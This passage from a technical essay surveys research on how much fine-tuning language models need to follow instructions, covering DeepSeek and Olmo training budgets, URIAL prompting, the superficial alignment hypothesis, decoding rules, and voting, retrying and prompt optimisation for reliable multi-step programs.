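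Large developers of open models describe the same methods at a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports pretraining the larger of its two models on 33 trillion tokens, about six times as many as Olmo 3. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist model for each area, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. It then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had written, a method DeepSeek calls on-policy distillation.

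For a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company used no new fine-tuning algorithms. It focused on software that generates tasks with checkable solutions and builds simulated environments where agents can practise, and it credits this data with essentially all of the model's gains. If that is right, a small team that knows the algorithms still needs the tasks and environments to catch up, or a model already trained on them.

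Fine-tuning can take a larger share of the compute when a developer starts from an existing model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 35,000 GPU-hours of continued pretraining, 17,200 of supervised fine-tuning and 763 of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning therefore took about a third of the compute, but all three stages together took less than a twentieth as much as the final run of Olmo 3 32B. These records also exclude discarded runs and tests.

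Developers of hosted models generally don't publish how much data and compute they use for fine-tuning or how they divide it between purposes. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10% to 23% of research and development compute at three major AI companies. This agrees with the Olmo 3 figures on experiments, but it doesn't separate fine-tuning from pretraining. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a hosted model's reliability comes from fine-tuning and how much from a better base model.

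### What the budget pays for

A developer's fine-tuning budget covers several things besides instruction following, including reasoning, which explains most of the difference between Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models. The institute trained both models on the same examples of written-out reasoning because this improved the Instruct model's mathematics and coding. That shared stage used about 70% of the GPU-hours spent fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model.

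In a later comment on *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Seth Herd wrote that reasoning needed its own training because people rely heavily on step-by-step thinking but don't write it down often enough for a model to learn it from ordinary text. Herd's examples of models with this training include OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. Herd's explanation supports the second premise for programs whose calls involve difficult reasoning. It gives less support to the conclusion that builders depend on hosted models, since DeepSeek and Alibaba released the weights of R1 and QwQ.

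Reasoning and instruction following are also hard to separate. In Xu and colleagues' tests, writing out reasoning helped models meet format constraints, so training for either skill may improve the other. Morrison and colleagues report that reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3's instruction-following scores by 8 to 13 points and its complex reasoning scores by 5 to 6 points.

Developers also fine-tune models to use tools. Ettinger and colleagues added examples to the Instruct model's data in which the model outputs a function call for a program to run. Agents need this skill, but a program that only summarises text doesn't.

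Training a model to refuse harmful requests can conflict with training it to follow instructions. InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when the result could cause harm, and when researchers told it to be toxic, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A developer who wants a model to refuse must therefore teach it when not to follow an instruction. Most program builders have little use for the part of the fine-tuning budget spent on refusals, and some would prefer a model without that training.

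The rest of the work shapes the style of a model's replies. Olmo 3's preference data, for example, favoured concise ones. Such choices can have side effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward replies that admit uncertainty.

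The total budget is therefore a poor guide to what instruction following alone requires. Pyatkin and colleagues come closer to measuring that. Their training took about a day on eight GPUs, or roughly 190 GPU-hours, while all of Olmo 3 7B Instruct's fine-tuning took about 6,600. They also ran it directly on Qwen2.5 7B, a base model with no prior supervised or preference training. The resulting model scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, and its IFBench score was higher than that of the Tülu model, which had received such training.

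The resulting model was poor at most other things. It scored 15.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the Tülu version scored 83.2. It scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of replies, and even the Tülu version's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 during the training. Teaching a model to meet checkable constraints takes few resources, but a program usually needs the content of the reply to be good as well.

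Large developers do fine-tune heavily, at least if experiments and data are counted, and this makes models follow instructions better, so the second premise is true. But it is weaker as support for the whole argument, because developers' budgets can't establish how much fine-tuning a particular program needs. The money goes into products that must reason, use tools, refuse some requests and please many kinds of user, and developers can spend more than the minimum that would work.

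### Predicting what people do

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at some tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (May 2026) tested how well models predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. They collected transcripts from about 208,000 participants, containing almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the response the participant gave.

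Base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families were better at predicting people than their fine-tuned versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they have grown. For Qwen's instruction-following models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models' predictions improved over the same period.

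Binz and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's most probable answer matched people's answers less often than the base model's did. Fine-tuned models may also give more uniform answers and so miss the variety in what people do, but that can't be the whole explanation, because uniformity alone shouldn't make the most probable answer match less often. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. People make characteristic mistakes when they reason, and training that rewards correct answers may remove those mistakes from the model.

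People building programs that simulate survey respondents, students or patients may therefore do better with a base model, although they lose the fine-tuned version's ability to follow instructions. Describing the person in the prompt is not an easy substitute. When the researchers added details such as a participant's age, nationality and education, predictions of that person's responses barely changed.

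A different kind of fine-tuning had the opposite effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of these experiments, predicted people's behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data.

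## Whether a base model can follow instructions without fine-tuning

The third premise is that a base model does not follow instructions, however good the prompt. This is usually true when the prompt contains only an instruction, even for recent models. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a 3-billion-parameter Mistral base model continuing an instruction as if it were the start of a document.

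Better prompts can change whether a base model follows instructions, so it matters which of three claims the premise makes. A base model *can* follow instructions if some prompt, or simple code around the model, gets it to. It follows them *easily* if this takes only a short prompt and little work. It follows them *reliably* if it does so on nearly every call, as a long program with no error checking requires. Most of the research is about whether a base model can follow instructions at all.

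### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, with "alignment" meaning turning a base model into an assistant. If they are right, a base model already has the abilities it needs to follow instructions and should need little help to use them.

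"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens. Most came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged the resulting model's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%.

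This was impressive in spring 2023, but all the models involved are now obsolete. The experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can achieve a lot, but it doesn't show that a model needs none or that it will follow instructions reliably. When Zhou and colleagues examined 50 replies closely, six did not meet the prompt's requirements, a failure rate far too high for a long program.

### URIAL, a prompt with three worked examples

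In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B reply to 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the same prompt and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of cases and in the top three in 92.2%. The tokens whose rank differed most were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". For words that carried facts, the two models' top choices were usually the same.

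The comparison overstates how similar the two models are when each writes alone, because the base model was always continuing the fine-tuned model's text. The models differed most at the start of a reply, so a base model given a good start may do well. Lin and colleagues designed a prompt to provide that start.

The prompt, called URIAL, opens with a description of a helpful and honest assistant, followed by three questions with full answers. One question is about types of renewable energy, and another asks the model to play a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. The last asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better. The answers start by engaging with the question in a friendly way, list several points where that suits the question, and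 end with a short summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request, so software can process it once and reuse the result.

Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's models rate replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly more than the 4.67 of Meta's fine-tuned version. Both the base and fine-tuned models ran at 4 bits. With the weaker Llama 2 7B, the fine-tuned version scored higher, at 4.47 against 4.33 for the base model with URIAL. Lin and colleagues cautioned that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning, and many language-model programs involve these tasks.

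### URIAL on MT-Bench

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, base with URIAL | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.11 |
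| Llama-2-70B, fine-tuned | 7.37 | 7.03 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B, base with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 | 6.40 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 8.96 | 8.51 | 8.74 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, base with URIAL | 8.28 | 7.14 | 7.71 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, fine-tuned | 8.78 | 8.25 | 8.52 |
| GPT-4-Base with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4, fine-tuned (March 2023) | 8.96 | 9.03 | 8.99 |

Llama-2-70B with URIAL nearly matched its fine-tuned version, but later, stronger base models with URIAL did not. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model gained 1.59 points on the first turn, while the base model with URIAL gained only 0.10. Either Meta's fine-tuning had improved greatly, or the new base model had abilities that URIAL did not bring out.

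On the first turn, GPT-4-Base with URIAL scored only 0.35 points more than Llama-2-70B with the same prompt, and a full point less than the fine-tuned GPT-4. So although Millidge thought GPT-4 had broken through a barrier, much of the improvement that programmers noticed in 2023 may have come from fine-tuning.

The second-turn scores are low partly because every URIAL example stops after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. It reached 6.71 when they instead kept the original examples and added three new two-turn ones, with a label to separate the two groups. The fine-tuned version scored 7.73. Mistral 7B gained less from the same changes.

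This weakness matters little for a program like Schlag's, which starts each call afresh with a prompt containing everything it needs, but it matters more for an agent, which typically works through a long exchange of requests, tool results and replies.

### Sampling settings and the choice of examples

Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one. URIAL's designers used temperature 0 with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be picked again.

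Zhao and colleagues found that these settings accounted for much of the success. With them, the base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, and URIAL raised this only to 7.00. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature. With URIAL, it stayed high at almost all settings, and the fine-tuned version's score hardly changed at any of them. Fine-tuning therefore makes good replies probable enough that the program's author needn't find the right settings.

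URIAL's written rules for the assistant made no clear difference, but its examples did. With six good examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. Its score fell to 2.13 when the researchers paired each example question with another question's answer, but only to 6.98 when they deleted the questions and kept the answers. The model seems to learn mainly what a good answer looks like from the examples, though mismatched pairs can make its answers much worse.

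Adding examples at random stopped helping after about 10 to 30. Choosing them carefully worked better. The researchers tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the best, and did the same for a fifth and a sixth. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the fine-tuned version. However, they chose the examples by their effect on MT-Bench itself, which inflates the result, and the gains on another test were smaller and less consistent.

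Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. On the first turn, the two methods did about equally well for Mistral 7B with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best prompt, which held 20 to 30. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better for both models. A small team with a few dozen good examples therefore loses little by putting them in the prompt, at least for single questions, though it must then send them with every call.

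### Fine-tuning on the wrong data, and three rules

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest change that would make a base model follow instructions. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the replies from the LIMA collection with all the instructions removed, so the model could learn what replies look like but not which instruction each one answered.

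The model trained only on responses still followed instructions. A language model compared its replies with those of a Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the complete LIMA pairs, and preferred them 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of these comparisons. The fine-tuned Llama was a lightly trained model, not Meta's chat version, so the figures do not show how a base model would compare with a commercial product.

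Hewitt and colleagues then checked whether the base model could already match replies to instructions. It gave the right reply a higher probability than a reply to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the fine-tuned version. The base model fails to answer because it gives other continuations, such as a further question, a higher probability than any proper reply. Training that makes replies in general more probable can be enough to fix this.

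Even models fine-tuned on the wrong kind of reply could follow general instructions to some extent. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B on one narrow task each, then gave them general instructions. The copy trained on school mathematics won 23.7% of comparisons, the one trained on poems 22.9%, the one trained on short Python programs 16.9% and the one trained on recipes 14.6%. The poetry model answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names. Only the copy trained on chess failed, winning 2.1%, because it answered nearly everything with a list of moves.

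Finally, Hewitt and colleagues left the weights alone and wrote three rules to adjust the base model's probabilities. Lin's token comparison had shown that few tokens need to change, but not that it is easy to tell which ones. A weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, and the other 5% could still be very hard to find. The rules combine with the base model as follows:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

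Here w is a possible next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score r, and p_rules is proportional to e^r, so a score of r multiplies the token's weight by e^r. Hewitt's blog post of the same name, *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, gives the main scores:

- The marker that ends a reply gets a score of 15i/250 at token i, up to token 250. After 100 tokens, this makes ending the reply about 400 times as likely relative to the other tokens.
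- Fifteen tokens get a fixed score everywhere. The left angle bracket, which base models tend to copy from the prompt's formatting, gets −4, which divides its weight by about 55. Words such as "I" and "should" also become less likely.
- Every token that the reply has already used gets −1.5, which divides its weight by about 4.5.

These rules raised the win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. The win rate was 10.4% without the rule on ending the reply, 14.3% without the penalty on repetition, and 16.3% without the fixed scores. None of the rules refers to the content of an instruction, so the ability to respond to it must come from the base model.

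This is good evidence that a base model can follow instructions, and about 20 lines of Python certainly take little work to write. But the quality of the replies was low. The lightly trained opponent still won about three quarters of the comparisons, and Hewitt and colleagues judged only one of the three replies they printed to be a really good answer.

### Skills that keep improving with more data

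Most of these tests use a judge that compares whole replies or rates their general quality. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) argued that such tests favour the hypothesis because they reward style. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems, the LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time.

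They also found that mistakes of format largely disappeared after about 100 training examples, while mistakes of reasoning kept falling as the number grew. Scores on every task, including IFEval, roughly followed a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

P is the score in per cent and D is the number of examples. For Llama 3 8B trained on Conifer, a set of prompts with many constraints, the estimates are a = 31.06 and b = 11.90. The curve gives an IFEval score of about 46% after 100 examples, 56% after 1,000 and 64% after 5,000. Ten times as many examples raised the score by about 21% of its value with Conifer, but by only about 12% with Dolly, a set of simpler prompts. The instruction-following results fitted the curve less closely than the mathematics results.

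*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared several methods of picking the best training examples. In all four of its settings, the model trained on the full collection did better on IFEval than any model trained on a selection, even though selection helped on tests of knowledge and answer quality.

Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification." Their results count against the idea that 1,000 examples are enough to teach a model to follow strict constraints. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the ability comes from pretraining, because a model might need many examples to fully use what it has already learned. The original hypothesis is too vague to settle this, since it does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities".

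### How much a base model lacks

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a quantity. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it reaches a given score. Task complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it has access to the model:

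C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, which consists of a range of inputs and a way to score the outputs. δ is the target score, and θ is the model's weights. The program P consists of a Python script and any prompt, training data or extra weights that the script loads. Its length is measured in bits and doesn't include θ, which it can also use. The hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit for "short" and instead measured the best score they could reach at each length.

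No method can compute the minimum program length for every task, but the length of any working program is an upper bound. The researchers built three kinds of program. Some put instructions and examples in the prompt. Others stored training examples and fine-tuned the model on them before answering. The rest loaded an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights trained in advance. The researchers used the model to compress prompts and training examples, so text to which it already assigns high probability takes few bits. They did not count standard Python libraries towards the length.

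Three base models, SmolLM3 3B and two sizes of Olmo 3, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. Each was taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. This is good evidence that a base model can follow instructions without fine-tuning.

The researchers measured instruction following by the average success rate on IFEval. IFEval has no training set, so they made one from 15,000 prompts with constraints similar to IFEval's. They had the fine-tuned Olmo 3 32B Think write ten replies to each prompt and kept the distinct replies that passed the checks, about 37,000 examples.

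With this data, the Olmo 3 7B base model reached 68.5%. A copy of the network with random weights reached only 26.6%, so pretraining had supplied most of the ability. But the base model needed a program of 2.5 × 10^7 bits, about 3 megabytes, to reach its best score. For the fine-tuned versions of Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, scores hardly improved once the program was longer than 10^4 bits (1.25 kilobytes), a length 2,500 times smaller. Roughly 3,000 of those bits are the script itself. Fine-tuning also raised SmolLM3's best score from 49.6% to 70.5%.

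Three megabytes is very little compared with the 14 gigabytes that a 7-billion-parameter model's weights take up at 16 bits each, but it is a lot for a prompt. In these experiments the shortest programs were prompts, and they brought only modest gains. Programs that trained the model or added weights to it scored higher. So the base model could follow many of the constraints, but it needed some fine-tuning to reach its highest scores.

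Some features of the study exaggerate the gap. Both fine-tuned models had already trained on data for IFEval's constraints, which could partly explain why they needed such short programs. The base models came from before midtraining, so the gap includes the effects of midtraining as well as fine-tuning. All the program lengths are upper bounds, so someone may find a much shorter program for the base models.

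Measuring a program by its length makes the gap look smaller, because length does not include the work that went into producing the program. Here, a heavily fine-tuned model wrote the training replies. Someone starting with only a base model would have had to get good replies from somewhere else.

### Information that does not reach the answer

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) examined what fine-tuning changes inside a model. It compared six open base models with their fine-tuned versions using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from the network's internal activity. If a probe succeeds where the model's own answer is wrong, the information was present but did not reach the answer.

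One test asked whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". The probes were right nearly every time in all the models, but several base models answered badly until they were fine-tuned. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, fine-tuning made the answers worse on average, although probes separated the two kinds of text well.

Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because fine-tuning mostly changed how models turned existing information into answers. But in the two models whose developers had published a version after each stage of training, the change in the authorship answers came from supervised fine-tuning and involved the early layers of the network, so it was more than a final adjustment.

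Schlag's group may have run into the same problem with OPT-175B, which was poor at judging whether a paragraph was relevant even though its probabilities ranked the paragraphs well. A programmer can sometimes use a base model's probabilities to get information that the model does not give when asked.

A base model is the better choice for some calls. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) found that a base model completing sentences recalled more facts than its fine-tuned version answering in a chat, for every type of relation tested. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Kimi K2 did about 30% worse than the base models on school mathematics when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, the fine-tuned versions did better. The researchers used different sampling methods for the two kinds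 of model, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

### Instruction data in pretraining

Base models are now commonly trained on instructions, so tests of them are weaker evidence about whether fine-tuning is needed. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining often includes data in the form of instructions, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models include such data.

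Olmo 3's midtraining included a lot of instruction data, though the resulting model is still called a base model. According to Ettinger and colleagues, 5% of the 100 billion midtraining tokens came from Flan, the collection of academic tasks written as instructions. Another 1.1% came from the examples used to fine-tune an earlier model, Tülu 3. These examples made up 1.45 million documents, more than a thousand times as many as Zhou and colleagues used to turn LLaMA into an assistant. At least another 7% of the tokens came from reasoning written out by other models.

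The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) isolated the effect of instruction data on test scores. It compared two models trained further from the same checkpoint, with the only difference being whether 7% of the data consisted of instructions. The model trained with instructions scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The developers released both kinds of model so that others could account for this effect. *FineInstructions* (2026) goes further and uses instructions throughout pretraining, converting ordinary documents into up to about 300 billion tokens of instructions with answers.

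Hidden instruction data can't explain all the earlier results. Hewitt and colleagues repeated their experiments on an OLMo model from February 2024 whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data. Training on replies alone raised its win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%, almost the same as for Llama 2. Ordinary web pages contain many questions followed by answers, which may be enough for a model to learn the pattern.

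*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes that pretraining data usually includes almost no agent interactions. Developers of recent coding models, such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5, therefore add hundreds of billions of tokens of long, agent-related data before fine-tuning. Without that stage, a base model may have little ability at agent tasks for a prompt to bring out.

When a recent base model follows instructions well, its developer may have moved some of the instruction training to an earlier stage. This possibility makes such results weaker evidence against the third premise. It makes no practical difference to people who download the model, because they benefit from that training either way.

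### Reliability

None of these studies tested base models by rewording requests and repeating the same task many times, as Dong and Rabanser did with fine-tuned models. A model could have a high average rating on MT-Bench and still fail on many calls. The indirect evidence is discouraging, because base models' results depend heavily on sampling settings and the choice of examples.

The Olmo 3 7B base model's best IFEval score was 68.5%. If each call in a program had to meet one constraint and succeeded independently at that rate, five calls in a row would all succeed in about 15% of runs. The fine-tuned SmolLM3, which scored 70.5%, would succeed in about 17%, so fine-tuning a small model does not by itself make it reliable enough for long programs.

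The third premise is therefore false if it means that base models lack the ability to follow instructions. Prompting alone is probably not enough for long programs with strict constraints and nothing to catch errors. But fine-tuning with as few as 1,000 examples or a few megabytes of added information can improve a base model considerably, which is far less fine-tuning than a large developer's budget would suggest.

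## Whether the surrounding program can replace fine-tuning

The fourth premise is that the surrounding code can't make up for a model that follows instructions unreliably. Programmers can try to compensate by restricting the model's output, checking replies and retrying, taking votes, splitting the task into smaller calls, or having software search for better prompts. How much each method helps depends on the task and often on the model.

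### Restricting output to a grammar

A program often needs replies in a fixed format, such as JSON with particular fields. The programmer describes the format in a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each can hold. Software can turn this schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next at any point in the reply. It then sets the probability of every other token to zero:

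p′(w | x) = p(w | x) / V(x) if the grammar allows w after x, and 0 otherwise

Here p(w | x) is the model's probability for token w after the text x, and V(x) is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the schema requires a single field called "value" that holds a number. A curly brace is valid at the start of the reply but not after the letters "val", so the software has to recompute the allowed tokens after each new token.

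OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports results with and without this restriction. OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, and its replies matched them 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark, compared with less than 40% for a GPT-4 model from 2023. When a grammar also restricted the output, the replies always matched. At 93% per call, a program making 100 independent calls would avoid format errors in fewer than one run in 1,000. OpenAI considered 93% too unreliable for developers, so it used ordinary code to prevent the remaining format errors, even though it had full control over the fine-tuning.

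The guarantee covers only the format. A grammar can ensure that the answer is a number, but not that the number is correct. A reply can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its length limit.

Open models had this technique first. In *OpenAI*, a blog post about the release, Willison pointed out that users of open models could already guarantee the format with jsonformer or llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Anyone who runs a downloaded model, even a base model, can apply a grammar to its token probabilities. Hewitt's three rules adjusted a base model's probabilities in much the same way. Users of a hosted model have to wait for the company to offer the feature.

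### Checking and retrying

Suppose a program has 100 steps and a single call gets each step right 90% of the time. If failures are independent and nothing catches them, almost every run fails. The table shows how much different techniques would help.

| Technique | Average calls per step | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 90% | 0.003% |
| Majority of three calls | 3 | 97.2% | 6% |
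| Up to three tries, perfect check | 1.1 | 99.9% | 90% |
| Unlimited tries, check accepts a fifth of wrong answers | 1.1 | 97.8% | 11% |
| Voting until one answer leads by four | 5 | 99.98% | 98% |

If the check is perfect, the program stops at the first right answer and fails only if all three tries are wrong, which happens once in 1,000 steps. Retrying also adds few calls, because most steps need only one.

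An imperfect check limits accuracy however many tries the program allows. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 first tries, it accepts 90 right answers and 2 wrong ones, and sends 8 back for another try. The retries divide in the same proportions, so 90 out of every 92 accepted answers are right, or 97.8%. In general, if the check accepts a share f of wrong answers and all the right ones, the accuracy with unlimited tries is:

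p / (p + f(1 − p))

For the 100-step program to succeed 95% of the time, the check could accept only about one in 217 wrong answers. Rejecting right answers also lowers accuracy, which would fall to 95.7% if the check in the example rejected half of them.

Software can check some tasks well, for example by running a program's tests, substituting a solution back into an equation or counting the words in a reply. But no short piece of code can determine whether a summary of a contract left out an important clause, or whether a complaint is urgent. A check can also test the wrong thing, as when DeepSeek V4 Pro's useless reply with five numbers passed the format check.

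A second model could do the checking instead. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), a second model reviews an agent's tool calls. With a hand-written prompt for the reviewer, the agent was right in 91.0% of the cases where a tool was relevant and 87.6% of those where none was. A longer prompt, written by automatic optimisation, raised these figures to 92.5% and 90.4%. The agent still made an error in about one in 13 cases where a tool was relevant, which is too many for a long program that acts on every result.

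Retrying also works only if the errors vary between attempts. If the model always fails on the same tenth of inputs, success stays at 90% however often the program retries. Dong's results suggest that failures cluster on particular prompts, so the table's figures are probably too optimistic for real programs.

### Voting and splitting

Voting doesn't need a check. With three independent calls, at least two are right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97.2%. A more efficient rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by k votes. If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, it wins with probability:

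1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

When p is 90%, requiring a lead of four gives 99.98% accuracy and takes about five calls on average. A step takes four calls if the model's answers all agree, and more only if they disagree.

Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one. If a single wrong answer is more common, voting lowers accuracy. For example, if each call is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, a majority vote of three calls is right only 35% of the time. The program must also tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers, but two good summaries rarely match word for word, and a model that judges whether they agree can make mistakes.

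Splitting a task makes checking and voting easier, because each call then has a smaller and more definite answer. But it doesn't always make the program more reliable. If one call does two jobs and succeeds 80% of the time, replacing it with two independent calls helps only if each succeeds more than 89.4% of the time, since both must succeed.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined splitting with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one reply usually managed five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

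In Meyerson's program, each call to the model makes one move. The prompt gives the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the disks' current positions and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting positions, which the code passes to the next call. For each step, the code samples replies until one leads by three votes. It throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and asks again. With GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small hosted model, the program made every move correctly.

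Throwing replies away mattered a lot. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones around one time in 1,000. Meyerson and colleagues also tried code that repaired badly formatted replies. With repair, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps, and on far more than independent errors would produce. Bad formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and repairing the format let the wrong answers through. A grammar could hide the same warning sign, since it produces the right format even when the reasoning has gone wrong.

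The vote lead a program needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By Meyerson's formula, a model that was right 90% of the time could finish the million-step puzzle with 95% probability if the code required a lead of eight votes, which would take about ten calls per step. The cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long sequences rarely match exactly.

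This is strong evidence against the idea that a long program needs nearly perfect calls. But the puzzle suits the method unusually well, because every step has one short correct answer and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested only whether models can carry out a plan, not whether models can devise one. In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models decide how to split the problem, and the results were promising. Even in the puzzle, the errors weren't fully independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting.

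GPT-4.1 mini is also a fine-tuned model. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, would have been cheaper. They used GPT-4.1 mini only because its hosted service was more dependable. The experiment therefore weakens the case for depending on hosted models, but it doesn't show that the method would work without fine-tuning.

### Searching for better prompts

Programmers can also improve the calls by changing the prompts. *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization* (Soylu, Potts and Khattab, 2024) used DSPy, a framework in which the programmer specifies what each step of a program takes in and returns, and software works out the prompts. The software runs the program on training questions and saves the runs that end in the right answer. It then tries different sets of these runs as in-context examples and keeps the set that does best on other questions. The method needs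 a way to score the final answer but not the steps in between.

Soylu and colleagues compared prompt optimisation with fine-tuning the model on records of its own successful runs. One of their programs answered questions that needed facts from two Wikipedia pages, using two model calls to write search queries and a third to write the answer. With Mistral 7B, the program answered 17.2% of questions correctly at first, 22.9% after fine-tuning alone and 33.8% after prompt optimisation alone. Optimising the prompts, fine-tuning the model, then optimising the prompts again raised this to 37.6%. Across three tasks and three models, some combination of the two methods did best in seven of the nine cases.

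Fine-tuning did badly on its own partly because the model had few successes to learn from. When classifying iris flowers by their measurements, Llama 2 7B got none right with the plain prompt, so it produced no training examples. Better prompts gave it more correct answers to train on. The comparison therefore shows how much a model can learn from its own answers to a small set of questions, which is much less than it can learn from a large developer's fine-tuning.

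Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced a method that rewrites the instructions instead of choosing examples. It works in a loop:

1. The software runs the program on a few tasks and records each call, the score and any error messages.
2. A language model reads the records, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the program's prompts.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, the software tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.
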